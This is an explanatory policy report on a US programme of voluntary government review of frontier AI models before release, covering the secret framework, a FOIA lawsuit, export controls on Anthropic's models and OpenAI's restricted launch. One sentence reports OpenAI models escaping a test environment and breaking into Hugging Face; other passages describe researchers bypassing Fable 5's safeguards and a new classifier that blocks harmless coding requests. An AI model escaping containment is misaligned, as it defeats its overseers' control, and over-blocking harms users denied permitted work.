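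The White House's launch announcement (2026) promised coordination at a speed and scale "never seen before", but named no participating company and gave no number of flaws received or repaired. Anthropic has said it would take part. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first, which is a fair judgement on the public evidence.

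It is also unclear who runs Gold Eagle. The Record places it in the Treasury, with support from other departments, while Wiley Rein's lawyers write that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it together. SC Media noted at the launch that the administration had not named an agency to oversee daily operations. Responsibility may shift again, because the White House is reorganising its cyber policy and operations after leadership changes, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

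Private groups had already started similar projects. The Linux Foundation runs one called Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard launched another, Athena, with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Cybersecurity Dive says both concentrate on open-source software, which is also Gold Eagle's main focus. If the three projects do not share their findings, they could add to the duplicated work that Gold Eagle is supposed to remove.

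A central store of unfixed flaws is also an obvious target for attackers. At the launch, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to pass on details of the flaws without leaking them.

The larger difficulty is getting companies to report at all. A cybersecurity lawyer warns in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) that a bank that reports flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, thinks companies may hesitate most when a flaw has no fix yet, which is when defenders most need a warning (GovCIO Media & Research, *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). He wants amendments that would protect companies that report their own problems.

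The main protection at present is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about cyber threats and defences. Wiley Rein's lawyers are unsure whether it covers everything a company might do through Gold Eagle, and suggest that contracts with the government could fill some gaps.

Officials regard the law as essential, and the senior official who briefed reporters in July said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Gold Eagle could continue if the law lapsed, but companies would have less legal protection and more reason to withhold information.

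Congress has kept the law alive through short extensions, and the current one ends on December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want lawmakers to use the annual defence bill to extend the law to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The obstacle in October was Republican Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

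## What is known about the review framework completed in August?

The agencies finished the voluntary review framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House has not published it. Outsiders know about it from a few remarks by officials, people briefed on August 4 meetings at the White House, and a list of withheld records that the government produced in a lawsuit.

### The briefing and the decision not to publish

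On August 3, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, and that the official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. The official gave no details of the contents to Axios or to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

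White House staff went through the framework with the industry the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) also lists Google and reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework.

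That same day, three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to release the text (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Many observers had expected to see it, because Order 14409 classifies only the benchmark that measures a model's hacking ability and the threshold above which a model is covered. The part of the order that creates the framework does not mention classification.

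The order does not explain the difference, but it makes sense because the framework, unlike the tests, is a set of procedures that a company has to read before it can decide whether to take part. However, the order does not require the White House to publish the procedures. The official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

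### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. On September 1, it sued four agencies, including the Treasury and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The group also wanted the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the review, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

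The first release was 132 pages long and almost entirely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in the release except the names of two White House technology officials. In September the government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement about documents, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government then declined to produce the key ones.

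The refusal came in a letter dated October 30, with an index describing each withheld record. The index covers 30 records and 60 pages, and the government withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026;
- a draft executive order on AI security dated May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing;
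- 28 messages to AI developers, sent between June 25 and September 17, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

This index is the best evidence about the framework because it comes from the government rather than anonymous sources. It largely settles whether companies saw a finished text or a draft on August 4, which Forlini had left open. It also shows that the framework is only seven pages long, which leaves little room for detailed rules on the choice of partners and all the protections that the order promised developers.

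The government's reasons for withholding the document have changed since August. They now include FOIA's Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information, and the government claims in the letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". In August, the White House official spoke of the framework as an unclassified document that the administration had chosen not to share. Officials may have classified it since then, or the official may have described it imprecisely.

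Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed in early November. If the case continues, a judge could still order the government to release some of the text.

### What the framework reportedly contains

Nearly everything reported about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the August 4 meetings. No company has published the text, and officials have confirmed little beyond the framework's completion. Most of the details first appeared in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

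| Reported feature | Source |
|---|---|
| Agencies finished it by the deadline | White House official |
| It is seven pages long and dated July 31 | Government's court index |
| It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Leak |
| Nothing in it restricts open models after release | Leak |
| Employees have limited access to a model during the 30-day review | Leak |
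| Models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them | Leak |
| Officials from several offices carry out the review | Leak |
| Developers should submit models that are close to release | Leak of officials' advice at the meetings |

The reported definition of a covered model is less precise than the order's. The order relies on one measured quality, cyber capability above a threshold. According to the leaks, the framework also requires a model to be closed, state of the art and a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. The classified threshold may make the definition more precise, at least for companies that have seen it. Axios' sources expected the framework to exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

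The limit on employee access is ambiguous. It could apply to government staff, as an ordinary precaution against leaks. Nolan thinks it may apply to the developer's own staff, who would lose some use of their model while officials examined it.

Her reading would make the framework considerably stricter, but the narrower reading seems more likely. Thirty days of restricted use would seriously disrupt a company that relies on its newest model to write code, and it is hard to see why so many companies would have agreed to that without complaint. The stricter version would cover more of the risk, because developers often use a new model internally for weeks or months before they sell it, and a review of only the public release misses whatever happens in that time. In July, a month before the framework was completed, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a test environment and broke into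 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The advice to submit nearly finished models is useful because developers keep changing a model until late in its training, and a test of an early version may not show what the released version can do. But by then the developer has usually planned a launch. If the NSA finds a serious problem in the month before launch, fixing it will probably cause a delay, and the developer will have a strong commercial reason to dispute how serious it is.

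### Why leaving out open models matters

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, run it on their own computers, adapt it and remove its safeguards. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and can cut off a dangerous user or withdraw the model.

This makes the exclusion odd from a security point of view. Nobody can recall an open model once it is public, so a review could do much good only before release. A closed model with the same hacking ability is easier to control after release, yet it is the one the framework covers. The reported clause protects open models only "once they've been released", so it would not prevent a developer from offering one for review earlier. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could do so.

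The exclusion of open models may not last. Officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering adding them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. A month later, a source told Axios that the framework still left them out (*Goldman CIO*, 2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had recently posted in support of American open-source AI.

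The administration has not publicly explained its choice. Politics and industry probably both influenced it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and a prominent advocate of open models, met Trump, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the briefing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

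Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. Including them in the framework would have achieved little, because a voluntary review depends on companies wanting good relations with Washington. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, such as trade restrictions and an NSA advisory discouraging their use.

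That argument explains why the framework cannot reach Chinese models, but not why it excludes American ones. Nvidia and other American developers could take part if officials invited them. Some people in the industry think the exclusion helps these companies because they face fewer obstacles. Others told Nolan that it could hurt them, since cautious customers may prefer a closed model that the government has looked at. Both effects are plausible, and the second will matter more if developers advertise that their models have been reviewed.

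### Which companies take part, and which models officials have seen

The government has not published a list of participants. OpenAI was the first to commit publicly. In the week Trump signed the order, it said it would comply with the review, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). Anthropic and Google helped with the draft. Nolan reports that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, which suggests that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia accept it too, but agreeing in a meeting is a weaker commitment than a signed contract or a public promise.

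Forlini lists the models that the government is known to have examined, or at least discussed with their developers, over the summer:

- **Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.** The government used export controls to take both off the market in June, then worked with Anthropic on their security before they returned.
- **OpenAI's GPT-5.6.** OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities. At their request, it began on June 26 with a limited preview for selected partners, and released the model widely on July 9.
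- **Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.** Google said on July 21 that it had given the government access before release.

All of these cases came before the agencies finished the framework, so they show how officials behaved without it. The Anthropic case was also plainly not a voluntary review. It is the main reason critics, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, regard the whole arrangement as licensing in practice.

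The earliest of the 28 messages in the court index is dated June 25, a day before OpenAI's limited preview began, so it may well concern GPT-5.6. If so, officials were treating a model as covered more than a month before the deadline for the threshold that defines "covered". The latest message is dated September 17, so officials were still approving partners for at least one model after the framework was complete.

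In the index, the government also says it withheld the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office. So developers apparently propose some of their own customers as partners, and the government clears them. That would favour organisations that already buy from a frontier developer over the rural hospitals and small utilities that the order also mentions.

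### How the NSA and the Commerce Department divide the work

No public document sets out who does which tests. Under the order, the Director of the NSA decides which models are covered, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has no stated role. But CAISI has the testing agreements with developers and years of testing experience. According to the leaks, officials from several offices take part in the review, so CAISI could run some tests while the NSA decides which models are covered.

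CAISI has become less visible since June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

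In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Taken literally, the remark goes well beyond the order, which invites developers to share only models above the threshold. A practical argument for wider access is that the NSA cannot know a model is below the threshold until someone has tested it. But developers are not required to provide that access.

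The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the order leaves too much to one official. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, points out that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the NSA makes a technical mistake, nobody outside the process can catch it.

Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These nonprofits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff with the right skills, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do for cloud services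 under FedRAMP.

This would help more with errors than with independence. The centres have no financial stake in whether a developer's model is covered, but they depend on the government for their income. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies that build the benchmark as an advantage, but an assessor whose main customer is the Pentagon may hesitate to tell a Pentagon agency that its test is bad. Another stage of review would also take time out of a 30-day window, though Liu considers this manageable.

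Her other, simpler proposal is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A bank or a power company could then check whether it qualifies, and outsiders could tell if officials had left out an organisation that met the criteria. The Center for American Progress gives an extreme example of what the current secrecy allows. The government could approve the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election and refuse its Democratic counterpart, and the public would not find out. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened.

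### Could the White House publish it safely?

Groups and analysts who usually disagree about AI policy have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, feared a system more arbitrary than Biden's. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from left and right was calling for the framework's publication. She is concerned about competition, because the large developers have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

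The framework's terms also matter to allied governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that nobody outside the process knows whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose the early access it needs for tests like the one it ran on Mythos.

Mitchell reports that the administration has defended itself mainly by citing national security and the fact that the document is still evolving. In court, the government has also said that the records contain confidential business information and protected internal advice.

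National security is a good reason to hide the tests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who is usually sceptical of AI regulation, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". It also seems unlikely that the whole text is too dangerous to publish, because officials went through it with a room of company representatives, several of whom described it to reporters within hours.

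The argument that the framework is still changing is weaker, because agencies regularly publish guidance and revise it later, and companies need to know about changes to a procedure more than about a fixed one. It may still be the more honest explanation. A columnist at Semafor suggested that people should not fear that the government is hiding the ball, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". The short text and undefined terms fit that view. If it is right, publication would mostly reveal how much the agencies had not yet decided.

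Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, gives the most detailed account of what the public should be able to see. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but argues that the government should be able to answer five questions about how it reviews them.

| De Mooy's question | What she proposes | What is publicly known |
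|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Unclassified categories of capability, a standard of evidence and a description of how the NSA decides | Three broad conditions from leaks, two of them reportedly undefined |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a specific legal power | Up to 30 days; the order sets no consequence when they end |
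| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | Partners apparently come from developers' customer lists |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Written reasons and an appeal to a different authority | No appeal in the order, and none reported |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction | No known plan to report anything |

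De Mooy's main precedent is export control. For decades the government has published the technical limits above which a product needs a licence, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Companies could work out their obligations without knowing how officials tested products.

The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because nobody chooses in advance how well a model can hack the way an engineer chooses the length of an encryption key. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict before training ends whether a model will face review. A limit on the computing power used in training could guarantee that, unlike a public description of dangerous capabilities. But she concedes that the limit would be only a rough screen, because cheap improvements after training can make a model much more capable.

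Even so, the government could publish a good deal while keeping its test tasks and the exact pass mark secret. It could describe the abilities that concern it, such as carrying out a long attack on a company network without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute has done something similar by publishing how often each model completed its simulated 32-step attack, which lets outsiders judge how fast models are improving.

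The rules of procedure are even safer to release, because they would not help a hacker. They include whom a developer should contact, when the 30 days begin, what officials may do with a model and when they must delete it. The framework may contain details of the secure environments that should stay private, but the government could redact those.

Publishing the names of trusted partners is harder to justify. Attackers could use a public list to find organisations that hold a powerful model, and developers can fairly ask to keep their customers confidential. Publishing only the criteria and the number of partners would avoid both problems. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access, so the total would probably not identify any of them.

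Publishing yearly figures on the number of reviews, how long they took and how they ended would carry little risk once the models are public. The figures would also show whether the framework has changed how any company releases a model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) left that question open in September, and it remains open.

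## Has the review stayed voluntary in practice?

The review is still voluntary in law, since Order 14409 requires nothing of developers. But within a month of signing it, the Trump administration had used a different law to force Anthropic's newest models off the market and had asked OpenAI to hold back a launch, which OpenAI agreed to do. Frontier developers now have good reason to doubt that they can freely refuse a government request.

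### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of security partners. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval before releasing it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

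At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

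The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. As Rozenshtein (2026) summarises Sacks's account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the letter was a reluctant last resort.

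Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released the same evening, said the method was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later named eight other models, some of them much weaker, that could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but its account is more specific than Sacks's. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

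Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a separate worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry matches Lutnick's reason better than a flaw in Fable's safeguards does, so the bypass may have been only one of the government's concerns.

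### The terms on which the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily for the next two weeks. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. He did not mention Fable 5. On June 30, eighteen days after the first letter, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

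In the June 30 letter, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic. The company's announcement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is more detailed, and its promises roughly match his list as follows.

| Commitment in Lutnick's letter | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks | A new safeguard against the reported bypass, and quick investigation of any later ones |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases | Early access for government testers to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help; work on a shared, voluntary industry standard |
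| Inform the government of malicious activity | Notice of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and threat reports before publication |

Anthropic also promised computing power and staff for joint research. It described its list of commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government gained by taking the models offline. Lawyers at Spencer Fane write that the specific terms have not been disclosed.

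Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". Early government access to new models is one of the things Anthropic announced, so the review has probably stopped being purely voluntary for this company. The letter is too vague to establish whether refusing access to one model would count as a breach. It also sets no criteria for bringing the controls back and provides no right to a hearing or appeal.

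The dispute also led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks risky ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also makes Fable 5 block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to go offline. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave a different impression at a House hearing in July. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the action rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Commerce has not explained the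 discrepancy between the two accounts.

### What an is-informed letter is

The June 12 letter was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that a specific export now needs a licence. BIS normally controls exports by publishing rules that apply to everyone. The requirement in an is-informed letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule usually involves. Kessler told the House committee that such letters also do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

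BIS had used these letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but says this use was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section before. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

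This power comes from the Act, which Congress passed eight years earlier, not from Order 14409. Lutnick could have sent the same letter without the order. As another article in Just Security points out, the order could not have created such a power because it relies on no statute.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Fable 5 is a hosted model, so it runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. When a customer in Canada sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, the model's weights stay on those servers. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, Anthropic has exported.

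In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies still rely on, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated the remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The House of Representatives evidently agreed, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both cite the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have that power.

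Commerce also relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule would plainly apply to a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights, but it is much less clear that it applies to a customer who only reads the model's answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls treating access to Fable as an export "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, because the technology stays hidden. According to the essay, Commerce will probably answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing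 this.

The essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. With effort, an engineer can reconstruct source code from object code. Yet the deemed-export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of slow, imperfect reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, it probably does not make a chatbot's answer one either.

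Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might count as such information. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, and the argument would support a ban on certain answers more easily than a ban on a foreign employee using Fable 5 to summarise a contract. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

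The worldwide scope is another weakness. The regulation applies to named countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign national, including those from close allies. Mayer Brown's lawyers do accept that the models' hacking ability gives Commerce a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence.

Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least "facially plausible", but he wrote before the letter became public on June 16, and lawyers who had its text were more doubtful. No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the letters is partly that of an advocate for a customer hurt by the controls.

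### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the model's release, so the company's cooperation began before the letter to Anthropic. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser then asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

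OpenAI agreed, and on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI had thought it might have to release the model in stages but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced the limited preview as "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch.

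It is disputed whether officials approved the partners or were only told about them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that their participation "has been shared with the government". Messages that the government later listed in court named partners cleared for early access, which suggests that officials approved them.

CAISI tested the model over the next two weeks while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and the company released GPT-5.6 widely on July 9. But a White House official said, in a statement that Mitchell quotes, that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models.

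The official is right about the law, but OpenAI itself said it had received a green light, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). Altman told CNBC that the company had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he did not say what they were. At a minimum, the government's request turned a public launch into a private one for 13 days.

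### The argument that this is licensing

Under a licensing system, a company may not sell a product until an official approves it. In an August piece for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner argued that frontier developers now face the functional equivalent, even though no law requires it. Both that piece and his October article in Lawfare call this "de facto" licensing.

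On June 26 the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post that reached much the same conclusion as his. When Trump signed the order, the post's author had predicted that the voluntary programme would really be involuntary.

The argument depends on the claims that developers cannot see the criteria, that they face a credible threat of export controls, and that they need the government's goodwill to do business. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

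**Hidden criteria.** The FAI post claims that nobody, including the administration, knew in June what a company had to do to win approval. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, calling the system "opaque, almost vibes-based." Since August, the companies that officials briefed have seen the unpublished framework, so the complaint is now weaker for OpenAI than for a small developer. Even the briefed companies may not know what result would satisfy the reviewers. But secrecy alone does not show that a company needs permission. Licensing requirements are usually published, so on this point developers may be worse off than if they needed a licence.

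**The threat of export controls** is the strongest part of the argument, and the best evidence for it comes from Kessler. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignored the order's review process, and that companies now knew this. Trump's order contains no penalty for staying out of the review, but Kessler's answer in effect added one from another law.

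Sacks's defence of the June 12 letter is further evidence that a voluntary request can become compulsory. If his account is correct, officials made a request, Anthropic refused it, and a binding order followed. Sacks offered this as proof that the government had been patient.

The threat still matters despite the doubts about Commerce's legal authority, because an order could ruin a launch even if a judge eventually struck it down. A developer that receives such a letter has to obey within hours or risk prosecution, while a lawsuit takes months. Legion went to court eleven days after the letter, and the dispute ended a week after that.

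The government has reasons to hesitate, though. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban on a frontier model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and European officials were already complaining about their dependence on decisions in Washington. It is hard to judge how often Commerce would use the power, because is-informed letters are confidential. This one became public within hours because a product with hundreds of millions of users disappeared, but a letter that stopped a model before its launch might never become public.

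**The need for goodwill.** Conner argues that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic, both in June and earlier in the year, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Developers also sell to the government, which can end their contracts. This is plausible but the hardest part to test, since nobody outside OpenAI knows why it agreed. OpenAI was already cooperating on GPT-5.6 before the June 12 letter, so the letter can at most explain why it accepted stricter limits than it had expected. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, so bad relations with the government did not stop it from releasing a model, though they may have made officials more willing to withdraw it.

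### The administration's replies

The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission cited the order's clause against mandatory licensing. But that clause does not affect Commerce's powers under the 2018 Act, as the letter to Anthropic had already shown.

A better reply is that the restrictions were short. Anthropic's lasted 18 days and OpenAI's 13, both less than the 30 days of early access that the order suggests. A Commerce spokesman stressed how quickly the department had acted. This argument is strong for GPT-5.6, because officials who wanted to control the market would be unlikely to have allowed the release of a rival to Mythos in under two weeks. It is weaker for Fable 5, which people were already using. Taking a product away from customers for 18 days does more damage than launching it 18 days late, and Spencer Fane's lawyers now advise companies to write contract terms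 that cover the sudden loss of an AI model.

Officials have also said they were responding to dangerous capabilities and had no wish to punish anyone. Some evidence from June counts against this. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls on Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans at first to impose similar ones on comparable models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes a vendetta against Anthropic less likely. "This is what's happening with models of that caliber," Axios' source said. That statement supports Conner's argument as much as it weakens it, because if officials treat every model of that caliber this way, they are running a system, and his question is what to call it.

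Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to a President doing it alone and in secret. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

### The releases since August

If the administration were running a licensing system, one would expect major releases to keep waiting for its approval. The most informative case since agencies finished the framework is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules, meaning it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human help.

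Astra arrived several weeks late, according to SiliconANGLE. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the delay to extra safety testing that OpenAI added after seeing how capable the model might be. OpenAI gave selected organisations access first, promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

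This looks much more like a company following its own rules than like the launch in June. OpenAI opened a far more capable model to the public within days, whereas GPT-5.6 had taken almost two weeks. Altman had predicted in July that the next round would be "much smoother". The government may still have had a part that neither side has described. In court, it listed messages about cleared partners. The last is dated September 17, two weeks after Astra's launch, so officials may have been approving organisations for the restricted version.

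Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models in the same week as Astra, so the framework has not stopped releases. It is harder to tell whether the framework delayed or changed any of them, because the government publishes no record of its reviews. If a developer quietly moved a launch by two weeks at an official's request, there would be little trace of it.

So "de facto licensing" describes June and early July well, when two companies could not offer their best models widely until officials were satisfied. Whether it describes the autumn is less certain. Staged release has become normal for models with strong hacking skills, but Anthropic had chosen it for the first Mythos in April, before the order existed. The threat from June remains, and Kessler has stated it openly, but no court has tested it.

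### What the two companies want instead

OpenAI wrote in June that government control over access should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, defenders and foreign partners. The company wanted "a repeatable process" under the order. Altman said he was content for the government to test new models as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

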